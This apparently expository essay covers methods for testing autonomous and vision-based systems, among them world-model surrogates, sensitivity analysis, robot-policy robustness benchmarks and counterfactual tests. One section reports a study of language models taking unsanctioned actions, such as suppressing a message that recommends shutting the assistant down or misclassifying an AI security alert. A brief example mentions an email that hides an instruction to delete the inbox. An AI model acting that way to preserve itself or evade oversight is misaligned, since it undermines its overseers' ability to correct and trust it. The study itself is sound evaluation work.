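In the grey braking benchmark, each of the four latent variables runs from −0.01 to 0.01. A proof over that range covers a definite set of images, but nobody can say whether the set includes dusk or a wet road. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) attributes the problem to the fact that generative models are designed to use these variables to produce variety, while a proof needs a tight set of images with a physical basis. A deterministic model, which produces one image for each state, avoids the problem but leaves out all variation.

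Akinwande and colleagues instead use a stochastic world model, a generator whose latent variables are physical quantities. The colour benchmark has one latent variable, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. They recorded 13,056 frames in a driving simulator, each with the car's state and the height of the sun, and trained the model to reproduce each frame from those values. The car's state determines the layout of the scene. The latent variable can only rescale and shift the strength of whole layers of the picture, so it changes the appearance but not the geometry.

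A proof with this surrogate holds for any height of the sun between the horizon and directly overhead, which is a condition people can understand. It also allows the sun's height to jump from one step to the next, so it covers cases that could not really happen.

The world model's images were also closer to the simulator's than the earlier GAN's were. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the world model scored 0.823 on frames from drives it had not trained on, compared with 0.489 for the GAN, which has about 130 times as many parameters. Differences are still visible at 0.823, and the reference images came from a simulated camera rather than a real one.

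### An object on the runway

The two state variables and two latent variables in the taxiing study do not represent objects such as a suitcase dropped near the centreline. The network might mistake the suitcase for a runway marking and misjudge the aircraft's position by several metres, and the proof does not rule this out. The guarantee would still apply if the controller happened to steer within the range calculated for the aircraft's current cell.

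A tester could add latent variables for the suitcase so that the surrogate draws it in different places. The proof would then cover steering errors caused by the suitcase, but not collisions with it, because the safety property requires only that the aircraft stay on the runway. To cover collisions, the tester would have to add the suitcase's position to the state and redefine failure. Dividing each of the position's two coordinates into 128 steps would increase the number of cells from 16,384 to about 268 million.

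Physical latent variables do not remove this gap, but they make it easier to notice. A model whose only latent variable is the height of the sun clearly does not include fog. With an unlabelled GAN variable, it's easy to overestimate how much variation the model covers. Cai and colleagues list the weather and other objects on the road among the things that affect a real image, and say that safety with the GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world. Akinwande and colleagues likewise acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their surrogate to the camera.

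*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) does not require a model of the images. It uses a sample of observations to set a statistical limit on the error in the perception network's state estimate, then checks that the system stays safe for any error within that limit. This covers a suitcase if the error stays within the limit, but if none of the sampled observations contained a suitcase, there is little reason to expect the limit to hold when one appears.

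### Do failures in a world model happen in reality?

A surrogate that is too inaccurate for a guarantee could still help testers find real failures. Akinwande and colleagues write that failures found in world models have been shown to transfer to real systems, and they cite *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026). That study does not show that a failure predicted by a model will occur in reality, because it tested whether a world model could detect failures that had already happened on a real robot. Ward and colleagues trained the model on successful recordings of a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre, then used the model's uncertainty to flag failures in other recordings. On average, this method flagged 95% of nine failed attempts and wrongly flagged 12% of seven successful ones.

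Google DeepMind tested this more directly in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025). The team adapted a video model to generate what a robot's four cameras would record as its arms move. This is harder than drawing a runway from a known position because the model also has to predict how objects move when the robot touches them, whereas equations supply the motion in the taxiing and braking studies.

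The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a robot policy. The model ranked the versions accurately, although its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. For the best version, it also ranked four changes to the scene by how much they hurt performance. Small and large toys placed as distractions mattered least, a new background mattered more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up mattered most. The team then edited hazards into the starting images, looked for unsafe behaviour in the generated videos, and reproduced examples of it with a real robot.

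Other world models often miss failures. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for small changes to a scene that sharply reduce a policy's success rate in a conventional simulator, then ran the same policy in seven world models. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the success rate changed less in the world model than in the simulator. In one task, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced the success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

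Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, found a similar bias on a physical robot arm. They altered successful sequences of movements, ran them on the arm, and kept those that failed. A model trained only on successful demonstrations predicted a result closer to success than to failure for 27 of 30 failed sequences. Training it further on other failures confirmed on the arm reduced that number to 10. In simulation, further training on failures also made false alarms more common; in one set of tasks, they rose from 31% to 38% of successful sequences.

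These results are compatible because a model can rank policies correctly over many scenes and still be wrong about the exact angle at which a bottle becomes too hard to grasp. If a policy fails in a world model, a tester has good reason to set up the same scene with a real robot. A lack of failures is much weaker evidence of how the policy will perform on the robot, because most of the models in these studies tended to miss failures.

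### Telling an agent's error from an impossible task

A sweep can also find failures that no controller could have prevented. In the braking benchmark, the car can decelerate at no more than 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs at least 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. The same calculation for every speed shows that about 3,300 cells contain a start from which a collision is unavoidable. A better controller could therefore make only about 150 of the 3,464 unsafe cells entirely safe.

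Most tasks have no such simple formula. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand et al., 2025) presents AIProbe, a black-box method that uses a planner instead. The tester first writes a template listing the attributes of the environment, its objects and the agent, with the values each may take. AIProbe then generates test cases by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each attribute's range into, say, 100 intervals and draws 100 cases so that every interval of every attribute appears once. Seven attributes then need 100 cases instead of the 100^7 in a full grid, but these cover hardly any of the possible combinations.

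For each case, the planner searches in the simulator for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal safely, backtracking when one leads to a failure. It uses no information about how the agent makes decisions. If the planner succeeds where the agent fails, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent. If the planner finds no solution, AIProbe labels the task impossible.

The clearest result comes from a grid world in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping in lava. Of 10,000 cases, an average of 6,815 had no safe route, and the agent solved all the others. A tester who counted only failures would have reported a 68% failure rate for an agent that made no mistakes. When Mehta and colleagues removed the information about lava from the agent's model, it failed about 2,138 of the solvable cases. They also tested a version of ACAS Xu, where only about 25 of 10,000 encounters were impossible.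 The number of failures there is unclear because one table gives an average of 54 for the unmodified agent and another gives 483.

AIProbe's verdicts depend on how well its planner works. In Flappy Bird, the planner's search ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 cases, so nobody knows whether those were solvable. For a simulated walking robot, AIProbe could not determine the cause of failures at all, because the simulator doesn't always respond to the same actions in the same way.

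All of the agents in the study read a few state variables. A camera-based agent would add another difficulty, because the planner searches using the simulator's full state. The planner could find a route around a glass hidden behind a box. If the agent then broke the glass, AIProbe would attribute the failure to the agent, even though its camera could not have shown the glass.

### Does a language agent have a physical state?

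The complete state of an email agent in a test environment is the mailbox plus the latest tool call. A tester can save this state, restore it and change one part at a time. AIProbe's template could describe some of it, such as the number of messages, the sender of each one and whether the user has asked the agent to wait for approval. A planner could also check whether the available tools are enough for the task.

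An aircraft's position and heading take two numbers, which determine the rest of the runway image fairly closely. But most of a mailbox is text that no short list of numbers can determine. A tester could use a language model as the surrogate, having it write the messages from a list of factors or a few latent numbers. The model would still have to choose the wording, which can change what the agent does.

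Cells are also harder to define for text, which has no intermediate points and no equations of motion to limit what can happen between two tested messages. The tester can only sample the messages that fit each setting of the factors.

Robot policies that follow written instructions already have this problem on a smaller scale. The Gemini Robotics Team varied the instructions by rephrasing them, adding typing errors, translating them and changing how specific they were. These factors are sensible, but an instruction can be rephrased in countless ways, and the team used only 80 combinations of scene and instruction.

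A list of factors can therefore omit a condition that nobody thought of, like the suitcase, or treat inputs as equivalent that the agent handles differently. For example, two emails may have the same sender, length, deadline and request, but one may also contain an instruction to delete the rest of the inbox. Unless the tester includes hidden instructions as a factor, both emails count as the same test.

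## Sensitivity analysis of the factors that change behaviour

Testers use sensitivity analysis to find which factors matter most. They change the factors and measure how much the outcome varies in response. Testing every combination of seven factors with ten values each would take ten million runs, but the methods that need the fewest runs can rank the same factors in under a hundred. However, this leaves most combinations untested, and some methods that use few runs miss failures that occur only when two conditions are present at once.

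### Changing one factor at a time

The simplest measure is the local derivative. The tester chooses a baseline $x$, nudges one factor by a small amount $\delta$, and divides the change in the outcome $y$ by the size of the nudge:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{y(x_1, \dots, x_i + \delta, \dots, x_k) - y(x)}{\delta}.$$

For $k$ factors this takes $k+1$ runs, one for the baseline and one for each factor. The result describes the system only near the baseline. Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* that it can mislead even there, because a derivative of zero may mark the bottom of a curve or a flat spot on a slope. For ACAS Xu, the derivative of the advisory is zero almost everywhere, because most small changes do not change the advisory.

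One-at-a-time analysis moves each factor across its whole range while the others stay at the baseline. This reveals thresholds that a derivative misses, but all the tests lie on a few lines through the baseline. If the baseline is in the middle of every range, these lines lie inside the largest ball that fits in the space of settings. The ball fills 79% of the space with two factors, 3.7% with seven, and 0.03% with twelve.

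Suppose a robot drops a can only when the light is dim and the camera is tilted. Starting from normal light and a level camera, the tester dims the light, and the robot succeeds. The tester then restores the light and tilts the camera, and the robot succeeds again, so neither factor appears to have any effect.

### Morris screening

Morris screening measures each factor's effect from several baselines instead of one. Each pass starts at a random setting and changes the factors one at a time, without undoing earlier changes. With $k$ factors, a pass takes $k+1$ runs and gives one measured effect per factor, so $r$ passes take $r(k+1)$ runs.

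The tester then calculates the average size of each factor's effects and their standard deviation. A large average means that the factor matters, and a large standard deviation means that its effect varies across the input space, either because it interacts with other factors or because its own effect is nonlinear. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) explains that the method cannot distinguish between these two causes.

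In the can example, dimming the light has no effect when the camera is level but causes a failure when the camera is tilted. Over many passes, the effect is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Its average and standard deviation are both 1/2, so the screening detects the factor and shows that its effect varies.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices go further and divide the variance of the outcome among the factors and their combinations. They require a probability distribution for each factor, and the standard version assumes that the factors vary independently. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $X_i$ one factor and $X_{\sim i}$ all the others. The first-order index is

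$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

This holds $X_i$ at one value, averages the outcome over all the other factors, and measures how much that average changes as $X_i$ changes. The total index is

$$T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

To compute $T_i$, we hold every factor except $X_i$ fixed, measure how much the outcome still varies, and average the result over the settings of the other factors. $T_i$ includes every interaction that involves $X_i$, so $T_i - S_i$ measures how much of the factor's influence depends on the other factors.

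Suppose dim light and a tilted camera each occur in half of all runs, independently of each other. Let $Y$ be 1 if the robot drops the can and 0 otherwise.

1. The robot drops the can in a quarter of runs, so the variance of $Y$ is $\frac14 \times \frac34 = \frac{3}{16}$.
2. In dim light the failure rate is 1/2, and in normal light it is 0. These two averages are equally likely, so their variance is $\frac{1}{16}$, and the first-order index of the light is $\frac{1}{16} \div \frac{3}{16} = \frac13$.
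3. When the camera is tilted, the light alone decides the outcome, which has a variance of $\frac14$. When the camera is level, the variance is 0. The average is $\frac18$, and the total index of the light is $\frac18 \div \frac{3}{16} = \frac23$.

The camera has the same indices. The two first-order indices add up to 2/3, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 1/3. The total indices add up to more than 1 because each one includes the interaction.

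These numbers depend on how often each condition occurs. If dim light and a tilted camera each have probability $q$, the first-order index is $q/(1+q)$ and the total index is $1/(1+q)$. At $q = 1\%$ they are about 0.01 and 0.99. Someone who calculated only the first-order indices would dismiss both factors, although together they cause every failure. The robot would also fail only about once in 10,000 runs, so a sample of a few thousand would probably contain no failures.

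### The number of runs

The usual way to estimate both kinds of index starts with two separate sets of $N$ random settings. The tester runs both sets. Then, for each factor, the tester replaces that factor's values in the first set with those from the second and runs the modified set. For $k$ factors, this takes $N(k+2)$ runs in total.

With $N = 1{,}000$, estimating Sobol indices for the seven inputs of ACAS Xu would take 9,000 encounters, compared with almost 90 million combinations in each of its lookup tables. The 150,528 numbers in a small colour image would require about 150 million runs, nearly all of them on images of random noise. Sobol indices are therefore practical for images only if the tester varies factors instead of individual pixel values.

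Francom and Nachtsheim compared the methods on a ten-parameter model of how metals deform. Morris screening identified the three most important parameters in 44 runs. For Sobol indices, they trained a fast statistical approximation of the model on 1,000 runs and analysed the approximation. The results matched a reference calculation that used two million runs. Without the approximation, accurate indices took tens of thousands of runs. One parameter accounted for about 70% of the variance on its own, and its interaction with another accounted for 6%.

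Image classifiers can show much stronger interactions. *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos* (Bahr, Poßner and colleagues, 2025) tests a network that checks brand emblems in BMW factories. Bahr and colleagues took 100 photographs while varying the brightness and the rotation of the emblem. Brightness alone accounted for 23% of the variance and rotation alone for 37%. The remaining 40% came from their interaction, which a one-at-a-time test could not have measured.

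The percentages are rough because the fitted curve had a relative error of 0.23. They describe the network's class probabilities, which makes the analysis grey-box. They also cover rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction, so a factory that mounts emblems within a few degrees of upright would need a new analysis over that narrower range.

### Seven factors and ten robot policies

Fei and colleagues tested vision-language-action models by changing one factor at a time. They started from LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in four groups: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. For each group and each of seven factors, they generated 500 altered tasks, or 14,000 in all. A camera change could move the camera up to twice as far away, shift it around the scene or turn it by 2 to 10 degrees. A layout change could add distracting objects from a set of 416 or move the target.

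The table gives the success rates in percent. "Standard" means the unaltered tasks.

| Model | Standard | Camera | Start pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
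| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all groups together | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
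| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| Average drop | | 62.1 | 60.1 | 25.3 | 29.6 | 23.1 | 39.8 | 29.7 |

Camera position and starting pose had by far the largest effects. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% on the standard tasks to 59.7% when the camera position changed and to 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose.

The camera result is hard to interpret because only the outside camera moved. Some models also have a camera on the robot's wrist, which gave them an unaltered view. Without a wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on only 16.8% of the camera tasks. Fei and colleagues also replaced the outside camera's image with a black frame. Three models with wrist cameras still succeeded on 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of tasks, but on almost none when both images were black. A model can therefore do fairly well on the camera tasks by relying on its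 wrist camera.

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed this alternative in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* by masking the wrist camera throughout. They trained a version of the newer π0.5 model with only the standard camera position, and it succeeded on 91.1% of the standard tasks and 16.8% of the camera tasks. Treating "camera" as one factor hides large differences within that 16.8% average. The success rate was 1.1% when the camera's distance changed, 13.2% when it moved around the scene, and 45.7% when it only turned.

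The layout factor also combines added objects with changes in the target's position. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, several models coped well with added objects but failed much more often when the target was in a new place. They concluded that the models had memorised where the target usually was.

### Robustness to wording

Rewording the instruction had the second-smallest average effect. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded on 81.5% of reworded tasks, which could mean either that it can interpret many wordings of the same request or that the instruction has little influence on its actions.

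In the first of two further tests, Fei and colleagues gave the models a blank instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Object tasks hardly changed, and they report a significant drop only on the Long tasks. In the second test, they asked for a different object, such as the tomato sauce, in a scene where the usual task was to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the examples they examined, the robot carried out the original task, such as picking up the soup when told to fetch the butter.

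The models had apparently learned to match actions to scenes. Rewording the instructions could not reveal this on its own, because a system that ignores its instructions passes any test in which the correct action stays the same. A tester also needs a change that should alter the behaviour in order to interpret low sensitivity to a factor.

The instruction did matter on some tasks, however. In the final benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 99.0% of reworded Object tasks but only 53.2% of reworded Goal tasks. The Goal tasks all use the same scene, so the image does not show which task the user wants. The low Goal score is hard to reconcile with the report that a blank instruction caused a significant drop only on the Long tasks.

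Newer models can still tie an action to a particular object. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained three models on a real robot to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back by 5 centimetres. All three were almost perfect on those tasks. When the instruction was to rotate the banana, π0.5 and another existing model failed. Only the model that Tsagkas and colleagues designed to separate actions from objects succeeded reliably.

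### Two changes at once

Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with two factors changed at once, leaving out wording because they considered the scores for that factor deceptive. They ran 2,000 trials for each of the six remaining factors alone and for each of the 15 pairs. In every pair, the model did worse than expected if the two changes acted independently. Twelve of the 15 gaps were statistically significant.

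For example, the model succeeded on 57.3% of tasks with a changed camera and 85.75% with a changed background. If each change removes a fixed fraction of the successes, starting from the standard rate of 97.1%, the expected rate with both is

$$97.1\% \times \frac{57.3}{97.1} \times \frac{85.75}{97.1} \approx 50.6\%.$$

The measured rate was 37.7%, but the comparison depends on what "acting independently" means. One could instead subtract both drops in percentage points, or combine the changes in the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure).

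| Changes | Adding the drops | Multiplying the fractions | Combining the odds | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and background | 46.0% | 50.6% | 19.4% | 37.7% |
| Camera and start pose | −0.7% | 23.1% | 2.5% | 19.05% |

Both pairs did worse than expected when expectations were calculated by multiplying fractions, but better when they were calculated by combining odds. A report of an interaction therefore needs to state the scale, because the same data can show a harmful interaction on one scale and a beneficial one on another.

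An interaction that accounts for little of the variance can still matter in practice. If camera and background changes each occurred in half of all runs, the camera would account for 88% of the variance in the success rate, the background for 11% and their interaction for less than 1%. But a tester who multiplied the two single-factor results to predict success under both changes would overestimate it by 13 percentage points.

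Testing all 15 pairs does not show what happens when three conditions change together. *t*-way test designs cover larger combinations by including every combination of settings for any $t$ factors in at least one test.

### Later scores on the same benchmark

For the final LIBERO-Plus benchmark, Fei and colleagues removed tasks that all or most models could solve, which left 10,030 tasks, so scores on it are not directly comparable with those in the table above. OpenVLA-OFT's overall score is 69.6%.

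Further training changed which factors mattered. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with altered scenes. Its success on the camera tasks rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and camera position went from one of the model's worst weaknesses to one of the factors it handled best. However, the training cameras were only 5 degrees away from those in the test. The training data had no changed starting poses, and success on tasks with changed starting poses reached only 30.3%.

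Results in 2026 were higher still. *TBD-VLA* (2026) reports an average of 83.5%, and finds that pre-training on a large amount of robot data raised success on the camera tasks by 58 percentage points. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall and 96.2% with changed starting poses, where the best model in Fei and colleagues' original comparison scored 46.2%. ΔWAM still has more difficulty with changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the scene. It also scores 91.2% on reworded instructions, but this test does not show whether a model follows the instruction.

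The same training method can affect different factors in different models. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) runs pairs of policies on the same 1,506 altered tasks and counts those that only one of them solves. In policies built on the Ovis-U1 model, the new training method gained 71 camera tasks and lost 9. In policies built on the Wan model, it gained 31 camera tasks and lost 28, and the largest improvement was on changed starting poses, where it gained 45 tasks and lost 10.

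### Twelve factors for a language agent

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger analysis of language models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The researchers built 11 test environments to study what makes models take unsanctioned actions, meaning actions of their own that violate norms or people's intentions. In one, an assistant chooses which workplace messages the chief executive should see, and can suppress one that recommends shutting the assistant down. In another, a spam filter can misclassify a security alert about an AI.

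One study varied 12 factors in two groups. The first group, strategic factors, affects whether an unsanctioned action would help a model achieve a goal.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| The model has a stated goal | Instructions to avoid misaligned actions |
| The model's goal conflicts with people's goals | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
| The model faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
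| People will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| The unsanctioned action would work | Date |
| People can read its reasoning | Label for the reasoning section |

These factors have up to eight values each, which gives as many as 7,372,800 combinations in each environment. Järviniemi and colleagues chose the value of every factor at random, independently of the others. Each run therefore provides information about all 12 factors, and each factor's effect is averaged over many settings of the others instead of measured against one baseline. They collected 628,653 runs across 23 models, and a language model judged each run against a description of the behaviour.

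They then fitted a logistic model, which adds up the contributions of the factors on the scale of log-odds:

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(F_1) + c_2(F_2) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12}).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of an unsanctioned action, $F_i$ is the value of factor $i$, $c_i$ is its contribution, and $b$ sets the starting level for each model and environment. If changing a factor raises the sum by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the odds double (an odds ratio of 2). A rise from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% or from 96% to 98% roughly doubles the odds. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 5% is much larger than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points.

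### What changed the language models' behaviour

The four factors with the largest effects were a stated goal, a conflict between the model's goal and people's goals, instructions to avoid misaligned actions, and instructions about acting independently. When a stated goal or a goal conflict significantly changed a model's behaviour in an environment, the change was an increase in unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. The date and the label for the reasoning section made little difference.

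Whether the action would work also had a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues regard this as some evidence that the consequences of an action do not strongly influence the models' behaviour. However, they often conveyed this factor with a subtle detail, whereas they spelled out goal conflicts over several paragraphs. As with the instructions to the robot arm, a small effect may mean that the factor has little influence on the system or that the system did not detect it.

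To compare the two groups of factors, they measured how much each improved the fit of the logistic model. Let $A$ be the improvement from the strategic factors alone, $B$ the improvement from the non-strategic factors alone, and $C$ the improvement from all 12. The strategic share is

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{A + (C - B)}{C}.$$

This measure averages what the strategic factors add on their own and what they add once the others are in the model. It is a Shapley value, which divides a joint contribution fairly among the factors that produced it. In the can example, it would split the interaction equally, assigning half of the variance to the light and half to the camera.

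The strategic share averaged slightly over half and was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Sensitivity to goal conflict seemed to increase with capability, but much of that increase came from one environment.

In that environment, a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as unsanctioned. Some recent Claude models asked the user to confirm first, which may be reasonable when the request conflicts with a decision the company has already made. Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the analysis without this environment and three others where the judgement was debatable. For the more capable half of the models, the effects of stated goals and goal conflict became much smaller, and the strategic share fell substantially. Results for the less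 capable half hardly changed.

The equal split also depends on how often each value appeared. For a yes-or-no factor with a fixed linear effect, the variance is proportional to $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the share of runs in which the factor is present. A stated goal was present in 89% of runs. At that frequency, such a factor accounts for only about 40% as much variance as it would if it were present in half the runs. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of frequencies is uniquely correct. If the logistic model is right, odds ratios do not depend on these frequencies, so they are easier to apply to other settings than shares of variance.

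### Tests that researchers tuned until they failed

The models typically did nothing unsanctioned in the first versions of the environments. Järviniemi and colleagues needed failures to analyse, so they modified the environments until some appeared. Doing this carelessly leads to what they call circular analysis, in which researchers use the same situation to find an effect and to measure it.

Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario in which a model faces replacement, and runs each version 20 times. If the true failure rate is 5% in every version, there is a 79% chance that at least one version will produce three or more failures, a rate of 15% or higher. If the researcher then picks that version, removes the threat and runs it again, the failure rate will probably drop back towards 5%, and the threat will appear to have caused the extra failures.

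New runs of the selected version with the threat still in place would reveal this error, but not whether the scenario produces failures only with the exact wording the researcher tuned. If it does, removing the threat might reduce failures just because it changes the text, and replacing an irrelevant paragraph might have the same effect.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested each modification on random combinations of the factors and on randomly chosen models. A change to an environment had to increase unsanctioned behaviour on average, not only when the model faced a threat. This protection is incomplete because they did not sample all factor values with equal probability. Goal conflict, for instance, was present in 75% of runs, so they had more feedback from those runs when tuning the environments. They do not consider this a major problem.

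Because of the tuning, the overall failure rate, 21% of all runs, also can't be used to estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Even after tuning, many models never failed in some environments. Claude Opus 4.5 had no failures in nine of the 11, so there is almost no data for estimating its sensitivities in those nine.

### What an additive model can miss

The logistic model has no terms for interactions, but it can represent some failures that need two conditions. For the dropped can, dim light and a tilted camera could both have large positive contributions, with a starting level so low that neither is enough alone. The model cannot represent a factor whose effect changes direction depending on another factor. Suppose that private reasoning raises the rate of unsanctioned actions from 10% to 20% when the agent's goal conflicts with people's goals, and lowers it from 20% to 10% when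 there is no conflict. If both situations are equally common, the logistic model estimates that private reasoning has no effect.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran only one exploratory check for such cases, described in an appendix. They tested whether the effect of knowing that an action would work depends on a stated goal, on oversight or on certain instructions about reasoning. This covered three of the 66 possible pairs among the twelve factors. They found nothing significant and did not continue, because they expected interactions to be smaller than the separate effects, harder to estimate, and likely to cancel out across models and environments.

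Another appendix shows how much the additive model leaves unexplained. For selected models and environments, the researchers ran the same combinations of factors 30 times each to measure how predictable the behaviour was. With extra factors specific to each environment, the logistic model captured about half of the predictable variation on average. The standard 12-factor version often captured much less. Interactions between factors could account for part of the remainder, as could details outside the model. In one environment, for example, the random choice of which transcripts the agent had to review made a large difference.

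### What a ranking of factors supports

A sensitivity analysis ranks the factors that the tester varied, over the ranges and at the frequencies the tester chose. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the range matters. The researchers rotated the camera of a real robot running π0 and measured its average success on five tasks.

| Camera rotation | Success |
|---|---|
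| 0° | 63.3% |
| 5° | 53.3% |
| 10° | 39.3% |
| 15° | 16.0% |

A study that stopped at 5 degrees would report that moving the camera lowers the robot's performance by 10 percentage points, while a study that continued to 15 degrees would report a drop of 47. The ranges for different factors also have no common unit, so a claim that a model is more sensitive to the camera than to the light partly reflects how much the tester changed each one.

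The ranking also applies only to one version and configuration of the system. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) tests a model that reasons before it acts. On the standard LIBERO tasks, the model succeeded 74.4% of the time with reasoning effort set very high and 21.9% with it set low. The seven factors in LIBERO-Plus do not include reasoning effort, which is one of the factors this model is most sensitive to.

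The ranking of factors could also be quite different for another outcome, such as collisions. A factor with little effect on whether the robot completes its task could still determine whether its arm hits a person on the way.

Within these limits, a ranking helps a tester allocate the remaining runs. The top factors are worth testing in finer steps and in combination with one another. A factor at the bottom is a candidate for fewer runs only if its range covered the conditions of use, its total index was also low, and it was relevant to the system's task during the tests.

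## Counterfactual changes that explain a single action

A sensitivity analysis averages over many cases, so it can't explain why an agent took one specific action. To find that out, a tester can use a counterfactual perturbation, which means rerunning the case with one thing changed and checking whether the action changes. For example, if an email agent deletes a message after reading a note that contains the word "urgent", the tester removes that word, leaves the rest of the mailbox alone and runs the agent again.

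For a deterministic controller with policy $\pi$, the test compares

$$\pi(s_1, \dots, s_i, \dots, s_k) \quad\text{with}\quad \pi(s_1, \dots, s_i', \dots, s_k).$$

If the two actions differ, the value of $s_i$ affected the action in that case. The factor that changed one action can differ from the factor that matters most on average. Camera position may matter most over thousands of runs, but a robot may have dropped one can because of the light. The blank-instruction test on robot arms and the propensity study of language models both gave averages over many runs.

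A search for any input that breaks the system also changes inputs, but with no limit on how many. It can show that a failure is possible without explaining an action the agent has already taken.

### States that cannot occur

A tester can change one input to a small controller and hold the others fixed, but the result may be a state that no real system could be in. Christensen and colleagues suggested giving aircraft networks the sine and cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself. For an intruder at 60 degrees, the network then receives a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.866. If a tester sets the cosine to 0 and keeps the sine, the two numbers don't correspond to any angle, because their squares must add up to 1 and these add up to 0.75. The network will still issue an advisory, but for an encounter that could not happen. The tester should change the angle and recalculate both numbers.

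The previous advisory in ACAS Xu causes a similar problem. Suppose the tester changes it from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. After one second, the two turns leave the drone on headings 4.5 degrees apart. The tester must either adjust the angles to match or assume that the drone started from a different heading, so more than one thing changes either way. The controller also might never have ordered a strong right turn one second earlier. Bak and Tran checked for this to drop states from their backward search.

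A counterfactual should change a cause and then recalculate everything that depends on it. *WhatIf* (2026) uses a learned model to do this for robot arms. To compare pushing a block with grasping it, the model keeps the same physical situation but recalculates which objects touch.

### Explanations read off saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues altered video games to test explanations based on saliency maps. They first surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on such maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

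Atrey and colleagues trained agents on Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and on Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man. They made three kinds of saliency map, one from gradients, one by blurring small regions and one by masking whole objects. Blurring and masking produce images that the game would never render, so they changed the state of the game, using a version in which testers can set every parameter, and rendered the new image from that state.

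| Explanation suggested by the map | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent aims at a gap in the bricks | Move the bricks sideways, with or without the ball and paddle | The highlight on the gap grew or faded depending on where the gap was |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score as a guide | Reset the score, randomise it, freeze it or count it down | The agent's results changed by different amounts, but the maps stayed similar |
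| The Amidar agent looks out for nearby enemies | Move enemies closer or farther away | The highlight on an enemy did not depend on its distance |

None of the three maps supported the explanation a viewer would have drawn from it. The score test is the most informative because it also measured behaviour. Changing the displayed score changed the agent's reward, typically because the agent died early, so the score did influence its behaviour. But the maps looked much the same whether the agent did well or badly, and the correlation between the change in the map and the change in reward was at most 0.27.

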